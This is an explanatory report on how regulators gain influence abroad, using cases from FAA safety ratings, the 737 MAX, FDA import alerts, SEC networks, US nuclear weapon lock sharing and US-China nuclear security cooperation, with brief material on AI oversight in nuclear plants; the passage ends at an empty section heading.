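The NRC is also working with France's regulator and GRS, a German technical safety organisation, on a method for introducing and evaluating software that processes language. Each partner contributes real examples. The NRC's example sorts and analyses written reports of events at nuclear plants, and leaves the judgement to experts. The partners plan to describe the method in a paper, but the NRC still described the work as under way in November 2026.

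The NRC's page on AI, *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry*, now mostly uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". The NRC gives no reason for this. The term normally refers to AI far more capable than people, but the page uses it even for simple tools such as software for sorting reports.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which brings together countries with advanced nuclear industries, has tried a regulatory sandbox, or supervised trial, for a hypothetical AI system that monitors a plant's live data for signs of trouble. The participants, who included regulators, plant operators and technology developers, wrote a mock safety case and examined it over two workshops.

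The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says participants did not think an AI system's ability to explain its outputs was enough where safety was at stake. They wanted several independent layers of protection, as in the rest of a nuclear plant. For instance, the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physical models when an operator uses it to justify running closer to a reactor's limits. They also wanted independent checks on data, and strict limits to stop the system operating in conditions it had not been trained on.

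Because the plant was imaginary, regulators could compare their expectations before any company had money at stake, but the trial could not show how a real system fails. The trial's report recommends that working groups write guidance on testing AI and on where plants should use it. So far, no regulator appears to have changed a rule because of the trial.

Regulators have also begun to use AI. At an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency workshop in March 2026, officials from 15 countries compared tools for summarising documents, searching regulations and improving simulations. They agreed that human expertise remained essential for decisions. If several regulators come to depend on the same AI model to review designs, they could all miss the same flaw, even if they don't rely on one another's work.

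## What can a regulator obtain by controlling access to a large market?

Regulators can share a review only with willing partners, but a regulator that controls entry to a large market can make safety a condition of entry and let foreign governments decide whether access is worth meeting that condition. The EU got old Soviet reactors closed by making closure a condition of membership. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has, since 1992, used its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme (IASA) to let a country's airlines expand in the United States only if their own government supervises them properly.

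### How the FAA grades other governments

The FAA's power rests on the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, which requires airlines to get a country's permission to run scheduled services there. US air agreements also usually let either side restrict the other's airlines if the other government does not maintain safety standards. Those standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, rather than from American law, so a government that fails an assessment has not met standards it had already accepted.

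The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes an assessment process that normally begins when a foreign airline asks the US Department of Transportation for permission to fly to the United States or to form a codeshare, in which a US airline sells seats on the foreign airline's flights under its own flight code. The department asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator is competent. The FAA then sends a small team of inspectors and a lawyer to visit that regulator for about a week.

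The team uses a published checklist based on ICAO's eight elements of safety oversight. These are aviation law, detailed regulations, the regulator's organisation, staff training, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance of airlines, and the resolution of safety problems. The team does not grade individual airlines, and it ignores airports, air traffic control and security. If the team finds failings, the government can show at a final meeting what it has since fixed. A country goes into Category 2 if its regulator still falls short on even one element.

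| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines already flying to the US | Can add routes | Keep their flights but cannot add more |
| Airlines not yet flying to the US | Can apply to start | Cannot start |
| Codeshares with US airlines | Allowed | No new ones; existing ones frozen or, as in Mexico's case, suspended |

When the FAA finds a country's regulator inadequate, that country's airlines can keep flying to the United States, but their service is frozen at its current level. A ban would strand passengers and invite retaliation. A freeze does the United States little harm, so the FAA can impose one even on a close trading partner.

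Since September 2022, the FAA has applied pressure earlier. Under its *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), the agency may first raise concerns informally. If it then notifies a country of a reassessment, it freezes that country's flights and codeshares at current levels before inspectors visit. It also stops accepting the country's safety approvals under existing agreements.

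### Mexico loses its rating twice

The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in July 2010 and restored its rating that December. It downgraded Mexico again in May 2021. Mexican airlines could no longer add routes to the United States, and US airlines had to stop selling Mexican-operated flights under their own codes.

The second recovery took more than two years. The downgrade gave Mexico a reason to change, and the FAA helped its regulator fix the failings. The agency sent experts several times under technical assistance agreements, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Mexico's Congress amended the country's aviation law in spring 2023, and the FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September.

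The changes did not last. In 2026 the FAA audited Mexico again and found 21 failings. Tania Carro, the deputy minister responsible, said "they are the same" as last time in El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026). Her ministry admitted that the same weaknesses had recurred in three American audits over 15 years. Mexico's regulator had too little money and too few technical staff, and both its inspectors' training and the law were out of date.

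Within a week of the first press reports of the 21 failings, the transport minister promised the regulator a much larger budget and 100 more operational staff, according to *FAA-Herabstufung*, a German trade report. Foreign peer reviewers had found a similar shortage of specialists at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, but they had no penalty they could use to press for more money. American auditors are due back in Mexico from 16 to 18 December, and El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reports that a final ruling is expected in February 2027.

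Mexico's record suggests that the threat of an FAA downgrade can get a government to pass a law or hire inspectors, but that the government may neglect its regulator again once the rating is safe. The regulator needs a new budget every year, but the FAA has gone years between full assessments of Mexico.

### Has the programme made flying safer?

The FAA's main evidence of improvement is that two-thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, while by 2022 about 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the share in Category 1 also rises when the FAA drops Category 2 countries from its list. It drops countries whose airlines neither fly to the United States nor codeshare with US airlines and whose regulators have little contact with the agency. Category 2 countries are more likely to meet these conditions because their airlines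 cannot start such flights or codeshares. If the FAA rated 60 countries, 12 of them in Category 2, and then dropped six of the 12 for inactivity, the share in Category 1 would rise from 80 to 89 per cent without any regulator having improved.

These figures also measure oversight rather than accidents, and no study seems to have isolated the programme's effect on accident rates. One country's accident record would not be enough to show an effect. If its airlines make 500,000 flights a year and average one fatal accident per two million flights, the chance of two years without a fatal accident is about 61 per cent. Halving the risk would raise that chance only to about 78 per cent.

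A better study would pool many countries and compare those the FAA assessed early with similar ones it assessed later. It would also include domestic flights, which the rating does not cover but the same national regulator usually oversees. Including them would show whether that regulator's work had improved generally or only for the flights Americans take.

### Politics and poor countries

Some Mexicans see the audits as a political weapon. Garmendia (2026), in *La nueva auditoría de la FAA a la AFAC*, accepts that safety is not negotiable but objects to using the Mexican regulator's failings against the country. The suspicion is understandable, because in October 2025 the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, withdrew approval for 13 routes flown by Mexican airlines in a dispute over access to Mexico City's airports.

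Mexico admitted that the failings are old, so the FAA probably did not invent them. Politics could more easily affect which countries the FAA chooses to reassess. Under its 2022 policy, the FAA bases that choice on a risk analysis that includes ICAO audits, inspections of foreign aircraft and safety complaints. The analysis also includes inquiries from Congress and the Transportation Department's current priorities, and the policy does not specify how much weight each factor carries.

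The criticism that the programme is hardest on poor countries is stronger. A regulator needs experienced inspectors, but airlines can often pay them more. In April 2025, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh and six small Caribbean states that share one aviation authority among its Category 2 countries. The FAA now gives each downgraded country a plan for correcting its failings, but the two governments must sign an agreement before the country can get practical help carrying it out. The FAA also accepts that leaving an inactive country in Category 2 for years can look unfair, and in 2022 it cut the period before removal from four years to two.

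A country with no airline likely to fly to the United States has little to lose from a bad rating, so the programme has little influence in some of the places where oversight may be weakest. It has the most influence on countries whose airlines are close to entering the American market. Kazakhstan, for example, had a five-day audit in 2026 as a step towards Air Astana flights to the United States (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*).

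An FAA safety rating can matter to a country even when few of its airlines fly directly to the United States. The FAA downgraded India's rating in January 2014 and restored it in April 2015, and India faced a new audit in November 2026. IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026) notes that Air India is the only Indian airline that flies directly to the United States. But the rating also governs codeshares, and India's aviation industry is growing fast.

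### How the FAA lost authority over the 737 MAX

The FAA has also had influence abroad because other regulators trusted its judgement of American aircraft. When it certified a new Boeing, they usually accepted most of its findings and checked only selected points themselves. That trust fell sharply after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. China grounded the model on 11 March. Britain, Australia, Singapore and the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, acted the next day, while the US regulator, the FAA, still said it had found no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March, hours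 after Canada did, and cited new evidence linking the two crashes.

The FAA had some reason to be cautious, since investigators had barely begun work and it wanted data before acting. China may have had mixed motives, because it was in a trade dispute with the United States and developing a rival airliner. But dozens of governments with no such interest also acted before the FAA did.

In October 2019 a panel of American and foreign regulators convened by the FAA reported on how the agency had certified the aircraft. The panel found that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Boeing employees had carried out much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so foreign regulators that relied on the FAA had also relied partly on Boeing.

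EASA then refused to treat American approval as enough. It reviewed the flight controls itself, flew its own tests and let the MAX return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It also said it would do more of its own checks on later American designs. Canada set its own conditions too, including a way for pilots to silence a distracting false warning. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

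A regulator can keep its control of the market even after losing its reputation for good judgement. The FAA still had power over foreign governments after the MAX episode. Only six months after clearing the plane to fly, it downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexico set about regaining its previous one. Foreign regulators also still start from the FAA's work, since few have the resources to repeat all of it.

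### Inspecting medicine factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead controls market access by judging individual factories, whatever it thinks of the governments that oversee them. A foreign plant that makes medicines for Americans must register with the FDA and accept its inspectors. If the plant breaks the rules on manufacturing quality, the FDA can put it on an import alert, which lets officials stop its shipments at the border without testing them. Since 2012, American law has treated medicines as unfit for sale if the plant that makes them delays or refuses an inspection.

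An import ban gives one factory a strong reason to improve, but it may not change the rest of the company. In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 medicines from two Indian plants owned by Ranbaxy. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Yet the FDA blocked imports from a third Ranbaxy plant that September and from a fourth in January 2014. At the fourth, inspectors found that staff had retested failing samples until they passed.

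Inspectors can also miss bad practice if a factory knows they are coming. The FDA usually inspects American plants without warning, but it has often given foreign plants weeks of notice. GAO told Congress in 2019 that inspectors abroad sometimes had to rely on translators supplied by the company under inspection. The FDA tried short-notice and unannounced visits in India from 2014. Katherine Eban, a journalist who investigated the generic medicines industry, reported that the rate of the most serious findings rose by almost 60 per cent. That suggests some plants had been preparing for inspections more than changing their everyday work.

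The FDA ended that trial in 2015, but announced in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits abroad. It said that foreign inspections had found serious problems more than twice as often as domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had advance notice. The FDA tends to choose plants it considers risky, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without inspections, so this finding does not show that inspections fail. Some plants repair their faults, pass a new inspection and come off the import alert. The evidence is better for repairs at particular plants than for a lasting change in how companies behave.

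The FDA's threat to block imports also weakens when Americans need the medicine, because a manufacturer that knows its product is hard to replace has less to fear. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found shredded records and serious quality failures at an Indian plant owned by Intas, which supplied about half of the cisplatin, a cancer drug, used in the United States. Intas stopped production and hospitals ran short. The FDA then allowed imports of a Chinese version it had not approved. In other cases it has exempted scarce medicines from an import ban, usually with extra testing.

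### Do ties to a powerful regulator change the law?

Aviation and medicines provide good case histories but few statistical tests. One of the best tests comes from securities regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has spent decades encouraging other countries to ban insider trading, which means using confidential information to profit from trading shares.

In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) used data on 116 countries between 1977 and 2006 to test whether two kinds of contact made a country more likely to pass an insider-trading law and, separately, to enforce it later. The first was a direct tie to a powerful regulator such as the SEC, which signed information-sharing agreements with authorities in 20 countries before a wider agreement existed (SEC, *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators*). The second was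 membership of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), where regulators share good practice.

Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt insider-trading rules, while countries that belonged to IOSCO were more likely to enforce the rules they had adopted. One plausible explanation is that a powerful regulator can easily see whether a country has passed a law, while officials learn how to build a case from colleagues who have done it. If so, a regulator that relies on pressure alone may get other countries to pass laws that they don't enforce.

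The study still can't prove that the ties caused the laws, because a government that wants foreign investment has reason both to sign an agreement with the SEC and to ban insider trading. *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws*, a separate statistical study, gives more weight to competition for investment, combined with electoral rules that affect how vulnerable governments are to domestic pressure. Countries may therefore have copied American rules more to attract investors than to satisfy the SEC.

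Kleibl (2015), in *Coercion and the Global Spread of Securities Regulation*, uses case studies and global data from 1973 to 2007 to argue that the US government and the SEC actively pushed other countries to set up American-style securities regulators, and that coercion mattered more than earlier research had recognised. On this view, some of the apparent influence of a network comes from its strongest member.

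The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier doubts that regulatory networks can do much without such power. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, he argues that they can solve fairly simple coordination problems when governments want the same thing. They struggle when a rule would help some countries at the expense of others, or when a country could gain by quietly breaking it. Regulators answer to politicians and laws at home, and their networks cannot monitor or punish their members. Verdier tested the argument on networks in securities, banking and competition policy that were widely seen as successes, and found that these weaknesses had limited all three.

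In finance, the results have been uneven. Verdier (2013) points out that regulators wrote detailed international rules on bank capital but made negligible progress on hedge funds and credit rating agencies. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), very few regulators in poorer developing countries have adopted the international banking standards in full, and some still use the much simpler rules of the 1980s.

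Verdier's critique can be reconciled with Bach and Newman's results. Banning insider trading seldom sets one government against another, and a country that refuses to ban it may put off foreign investors, so Verdier would expect a network to do fairly well on this problem. The results give less reason to expect success where a safety rule would impose heavy costs on one country's industry but not on its rivals.

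### When market access works

A regulator can obtain changes only if the foreign government or company wants entry enough to pay for them. How much that particular government stands to gain or lose matters more than the total size of the market. Mexico risked losing many American routes and partnerships, while Kazakhstan stood to gain its first.

The regulator also needs a standard that it can check. The FAA's checklist works well for laws, manuals and staff numbers, which a team can examine in a week. It is harder to check whether a factory records its tests honestly when no inspector is present. A poor measure can make matters worse, because the side under pressure will concentrate on whatever the inspectors look at. Surprise visits help. It also helps if both sides accepted the standard before the dispute began, because a government can more easily dismiss a demand to adopt another country's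 rules as interference.

A regulator must be able to carry out its threat without doing too much harm at home. A threat to freeze new flights is more credible than a threat to ban a scarce cancer drug, even though the drug may be more dangerous. Regulators can make their threats more credible by finding other suppliers in advance and by choosing penalties that increase in steps.

A regulator needs skilled staff to use access to a large market as leverage. Bach and Newman (2005) argue in *Even Giants Need a Club* that studies of international influence had focused on market size and neglected the strength of domestic regulatory institutions. The FAA, for example, needs inspectors and lawyers who can assess a foreign authority, and the 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of a regulator not understanding a product well enough.

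The regulator also has to keep checking other countries' safety oversight. The FAA has concluded that its information on a country is unreliable after two years without regular contact on safety oversight. Mexico's failings returned even though its airlines never stopped flying to the United States.

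## How can rivals share security methods without giving away secrets?

The FAA can publish the checklist it uses to grade foreign regulators, because knowing the list does not help anyone attack an aircraft. Security methods are harder to share, because describing a method also helps attackers, and a government that asks for a better method admits that its own is weak.

A government that receives help may also suspect a trap. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American locks for nuclear weapons would contain a secret switch to turn the weapons off.

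Experts who visit a rival often collect intelligence. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to tour China's test site at Lop Nur. He brought home pieces of rock, which Los Alamos wanted because the ground at a site affects how strongly distant instruments register a nuclear test. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts the visit in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

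### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, so a thief or a disobedient officer cannot set it off. Early versions were little more than combination locks on the arming circuit. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead, allow only a few wrong attempts and are very hard to bypass.

A country's enemies also benefit from these locks, because an unauthorised launch could be aimed at them. Yet the United States has shared such methods with some rivals and withheld them from others. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain why by studying four decisions about nuclear safety and security methods.

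| Country | Period | Methods | US decision | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared | Already a major nuclear power; nearly at war with the US in 1962 |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld | Much smaller arsenal; American fears of spying |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld | Tested its first weapons in 1998 |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared | Arsenal comparable to the American one; fears of theft after the Soviet collapse |

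Ding explains this by how complicated the method is. One government can explain a simple idea to another in a conversation. Once Soviet engineers knew roughly what the American locks did, they could design their own. The Americans gave away little, and the Soviets did not have to put a foreign device in their weapons.

Complex methods also require tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Engineers who fit a lock deep inside a warhead need to know how its circuits will behave in a fire or after 20 years in storage. A foreign adviser can't help much without discussing the warhead's design, which is what its owner most wants to hide. Ding argues that governments share complex methods only when engineers from the two countries have regular contact. The engineers then learn how to help without discussing secrets, and come to trust each other's motives.

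American and Russian engineers had this kind of contact under an agreement signed in 1994. They worked together on the safety of stored warheads, the ageing of explosives and accident response, according to *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011). The agreement expired in 2005, but at least one joint project continued until 2008.

All four of Ding's cases involve weapons laboratories and the governments that control them, not civil regulators. Civil regulators usually have fewer secrets to protect, so these cases may make it look harder than it is to share ways of protecting a power plant or a hospital's radioactive sources.

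### Why American laboratories did not help make China's weapons safer

Hecker's account of China gives politics a larger role than Ding's theory does. Agnew returned from Lop Nur with a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. The US Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. The treaty forbids countries with nuclear weapons to help others acquire them. It recognises China, but not Pakistan, as a nuclear-weapon state, so this objection seems weaker for China.

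By 1994 scientists at Los Alamos had concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on safe design to keep its nuclear weapons safe. The weapons apparently lacked a feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the ordinary explosives at a single point. The Chinese were interested in working on weapons safety. After visiting the academy that designs China's warheads, Hecker recommended such work to the Energy Department.

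The State Department approved an exchange between US and Chinese laboratories but limited it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Many officials worried about spying and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. A group from six parts of the US government supervised the exchange, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

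In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads, and China broke off contact with the American laboratories. A panel reporting to the head of US intelligence agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of scientific contacts, which it thought could be valuable for safety. Hecker says the government and Congress ignored this advice.

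Scientists on both sides tried to resume their cooperation in 2004. The Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the US nuclear weapons agency could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not "beneficial". The Chinese insisted for personal reasons, because many people in China believed the Cox committee and thought the country's celebrated weapons pioneers had copied American work. The two sides never agreed on a letter, and the weapons laboratories did not resume their exchange.

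So it was not enough for scientists to know each other. Ding could reply that the Americans and Chinese had never worked together regularly on weapons safety, as the Americans and Russians had. But one reason they hadn't was that Washington forbade it. If governments decide how much contact engineers may have for political reasons, it is hard to separate the effect of contact from the effect of politics.

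Four cases can't settle the matter. The United States was the one sharing in all of them, and it shared complex methods only with Russia. Russia differed from China and Pakistan in several ways besides contact. American officials feared that the Soviet collapse would leave weapons and material unguarded, and Russia had less to gain from American secrets because of its long experience with warheads. By Hecker's count, the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China about 45. The four cases also concern what the United States chose to share, which doesn't show whether anyone's weapons became safer.

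Ding's theory is still a useful warning that if governments wait for an emergency before letting their engineers meet, the engineers may have time to share only the simplest ideas.

### Could help make matters worse?

A government may take more risks with its weapons if they are safer. A country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles for fear of theft might mount the warheads once it has reliable locks, which would leave less time to correct a false alarm. Western aid to old Soviet reactors raised a similar problem.

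Help can also look like approval. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite American objections. If the United States had then helped improve the weapons, other governments might have concluded that it would eventually assist anyone who built a bomb. After 2001, it compromised by giving Pakistan equipment such as night-vision goggles and radiation detectors, but not American locks, according to the same New York Times report. Guards can use such equipment without revealing how a warhead works.

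Safety work and weapons development can also be hard to separate. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's group that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whom Hecker cites, found that this test demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead, which later helped China put several warheads on one missile. A test in July 1996 did improve safety, by bringing in explosives that are much less likely to go off in an accident. An American adviser on weapons safety might therefore have helped China make its weapons more advanced as well as safer.

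Withholding American help did not stop China from modernising its weapons. Hecker and his colleagues suspected as early as 1994 that Russia had helped China with permissive action links. The case for refusing help is strongest where a country has few weapons and keeps them locked away, because help could change how it deploys them. It is weaker where a rival already has weapons ready to fire.

### Sharing a method without showing the real thing

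American and Russian engineers found one way to avoid both traps and leaks. A Russian institute used only Russian technology to develop an automatic system for monitoring warheads in storage and transit. It tested the system in a simulated storage site, and engineers from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, helped evaluate the design and results. Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia, reports that the project ended in December 2008, just before a planned test of the whole system.

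In June 1998, the American laboratories and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a research institute in Beijing, spent a week at a civilian site demonstrating equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material. Chinese officials could see how the parts worked together without any American having to enter a weapons plant. Hecker says the weapons academy later learned from the civilian institute.

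Experts can also discuss threats and leave the equipment to each country. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe workshops that Stanford University held with Chinese nuclear specialists from 2014. The participants studied how terrorists might smuggle nuclear material or build a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. They then worked out what a security system would have to do. The organisers reasoned that China could by then build any equipment it needed, so there was little point in risking a dispute over technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) proposes similar caution for AI, with talks on incident reporting and risk management instead of technical help.

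Persuading the other side that a threat exists can take longer than explaining the remedy. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they said it was not a problem in China. They changed their minds after several visits and discussions, which covered the September 2001 attacks and the nuclear material the Soviet Union had left at a test site in Kazakhstan.

### What American visitors find at foreign nuclear sites

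Since 1974, the United States has sent teams to check how well foreign facilities protect nuclear material it supplied. These visits can show whether a real site is well guarded, which simulations and workshops cannot. The Energy Department usually leads the teams, which include staff from the State Department and the NRC.

The teams have no right of entry. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) found that none of the 27 cooperation agreements then in force let the United States verify a buyer's promise to protect the material. The NRC can refuse an export licence if a country's security is inadequate, but it cannot enforce the promise once the material has arrived.

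The visitors judge sites against voluntary IAEA guidelines instead of American rules. The guidelines group nuclear material by how useful it would be for a bomb. The most dangerous category starts at 2 kilograms of separated plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in unused highly enriched uranium (uranium concentrated enough for a weapon). The guidelines recommend measures such as vaults, fences with sensors, alarms and trained guards, and leave each government responsible for its own system.

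Shared guidelines make advice easier to accept, but they don't end arguments. In the early 2000s, the supervisor of a research reactor rejected an American team's criticisms, arguing that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. The IAEA also sends international teams to countries that ask for them. By the end of 2010 it had completed 49 such missions in about 30 countries, and American experts often took part.

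Between 1994 and 2010 the American teams made 55 visits. They found that sites met the guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. On the other seven, the team could not assess the site or the records were missing. The teams gave priority to places with dangerous material or known problems, so these figures do not show how well the average site was protected.

The Americans were slow to follow up, taking at least five years to return in 13 of the 21 cases where a site fell short. They also aimed to visit every country holding the most dangerous material at least once every five years. GAO estimated that they had met this goal for two countries since 1987 and missed it for 21. Officials replied that embassy staff and other visiting experts also checked on improvements.

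Some visits led to changes. At one site, an American team recommended fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later saw an armed guard, a 12-foot fence under construction and motion detectors around the whole complex, although they were not allowed into the building. Officials in the country said the advice had led their government to approve a new protection plan. At another site, however, staff described a recent visit as a "tour" that left them with no written advice.

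The United States had the most influence when a country wanted more nuclear material. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a partner applied for American highly enriched uranium and a team then visited the site. This leverage has declined as research reactors have switched to less dangerous fuel, although American agencies have begun arranging visits before approving sales of low-enriched uranium.

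The Energy Department argued that the best sign of success was that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign site since the 1970s, when two fuel rods disappeared. GAO was not persuaded, because the United States did not have a full list of what it had sent abroad or where it was. A country may also go decades without a theft because nobody has tried to steal anything.

GAO recommended that future agreements include a right to inspect security. The State Department told GAO in 2015 that it had not acted on this because it did not think partners would agree. The agreements are reciprocal, so such a right could have let foreign governments inspect American sites too.

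The agencies improved their planning, and in 2012 the Energy Department adopted a formal method for deciding which sites to visit first. Even so, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) identified 11 important sites that no American team had visited for more than 20 years. Together they held over 3,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the United States. GAO has since recorded that, where teams had permission, they visited almost all the sites with the most dangerous material. However, GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023) found that some countries still protected their nuclear facilities poorly.

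### A training centre built with a rival

China's civilian nuclear agencies kept working with the United States after the weapons laboratories stopped, although their work with the American laboratories paused for a few years. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near the venues and removed thousands of radioactive sources from other sites. The NRC continued its separate work with China on reactor safety.

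In January 2011 the United States and China agreed to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which China had promised at an international summit the year before. The Americans helped with the design, and Pregenzer wrote that the areas for testing security equipment would largely copy Sandia's. The centre opened in March 2016. A Chinese state body runs it and trains security staff from across Asia and the Pacific to test equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smuggling. Nobody appears to have published evidence of how this training changed security at the trainees' own sites.

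Official cooperation on nuclear security has since lapsed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, blames strategic competition between the two countries. Simon Thorpe, a fellow there, adds that talks can become too damaging for officials when relations are bad, even if the subject is unrelated to the dispute.

Experts still meet unofficially. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI, a Chinese arms control association and the body that runs the training centre held a dialogue there, one of several since 2018. According to Thorpe, participants agreed that people must stay involved whenever nuclear facilities use AI, and that small modular reactors would need extra protection that could cancel much of their cost advantage. Both delegations said nuclear facilities should never be military targets. They also discussed a 2027 conference to review the main treaty on protecting nuclear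 material.

These talks keep experts in touch, but their conclusions are not binding. According to an assessment Hecker cites, similar American-Chinese talks on nuclear weapons helped each side understand the other better but brought no lasting change in policy. A deputy director of the Chinese state body spoke at the July meeting, so the meeting's conclusions may at least reach the people who train China's guards.

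### What each side gained and lost

Hecker has seen more of this cooperation than almost any other American, but he helped create it and has reason to defend it. On his first visit to the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 1994, he found security practices "lax or non-existent". He reports a dramatic improvement over some 40 later visits to China and credits much of it to cooperation with the United States.

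Hecker believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all of China's nuclear sites. But he also writes that the Americans do not know how much the military adopted, because they lost direct contact in 1999. His evidence is therefore good for the civilian institutes he visited but much weaker for the places that hold weapons.

The exchange gave the United States a view of a secretive weapons programme, including facilities that its experts had never seen. When the exchange ended, the United States lost most of that view, and early discussions about weapons safety and ways to verify a nuclear test ban stopped.

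China gained more than better security from the cooperation. Hecker thinks its scientists were less interested in particular American secrets than in how American laboratories trained people and organised research. China later rebuilt its weapons academy, which now has about 23,000 staff, along similar lines. Critics of cooperation could fairly count this as a drawback, since a visitor can learn how a good laboratory works without seeing classified documents. Hecker argues that China would have caught up anyway, and that most of the academy's growth came after American contact ended.

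After the exchange ended, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russian institutes, and a 2020 Chinese letter described the relationship as long-term and continuing. Hecker concludes from Russian sources that this work has focused on science useful for weapons rather than the security and safety questions the Americans had wanted to discuss.

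## What explains China's safety gains in nuclear power and aviation?

China's airlines and nuclear plants offer a better test of foreign influence than its weapons laboratories, because more outsiders were involved and some of the results are public. After a series of fatal crashes between 1990 and 2002, Chinese airlines were known as among the most dangerous in the world, according to New York University's Marron Institute. They went almost all of the 2010s without a fatal crash. China also built dozens of nuclear reactors without a known serious accident. Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear weapon locks, told Schmidt Sciences that he found this record puzzling and set out to explain it.

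Foreign regulators, international bodies and industry associations worked with China while it was making these gains. At the same time, the Chinese government was reforming its own regulators, and airlines and power companies were buying newer equipment.

### How much safer did China become?

China's rate of aviation incidents fell from 183.3 per million flight hours in 1994 to 28.4 in 2008, a drop of about 85 per cent. Incidents are events short of an accident, such as a near collision, and the count depends partly on whether crews report them. *Promote a Positive and Just Safety Culture*, a paper China submitted to ICAO, reports that incidents caused by human error began to fall in September 2020 in the country's north-east, where the authorities were scoring staff on behaviour and discipline. By December there were none. Staff may have become more careful, or they may have stopped reporting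 mistakes that could lower their scores.

Fatal crashes are much harder to hide. According to the same paper, China's rate of major accidents, averaged over ten years, fell from 0.097 per million flight hours in 2010 to zero in 2020. If Chinese airlines flew 80 million hours in the decade to 2020, which is probably an underestimate, they would have had about eight major accidents at the old rate, and the chance of having none would have been less than 1 in 2,000. The old rate is based on only a few accidents, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the change. The run without a major accident ended in March 2022, when a China Eastern flight crashed and killed all 132 people on board.

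The nuclear evidence is weaker. Chinese plants improved on the indicators that operators share with one another, such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. By 2013 China had reported no event above Level 2 on the seven-level international scale (Nakano, *The United States and China*, 2013). But each country rates its own events, and independent data on Chinese incidents are scarce. The government's 2019 white paper *Nuclear Safety in China* (published by China Daily) says the authorities release incident information promptly. In 2021, though, the public learned from American news reports that fuel at the Taishan plant was damaged, after a French supplier had asked the US government for permission to help. China's regulator then confirmed the damage and said there had been no leak.

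A country's average can also improve because it adds new plants. Suppose a country has 10 old reactors that each have one unplanned shutdown a year. If it adds 20 new ones that average 0.4, the national average falls from 1.0 to 0.6 even though no reactor has improved. China had 11 operating reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011 and 59 by mid-2025, so new plants could account for much of its progress.

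### The case for the industry associations

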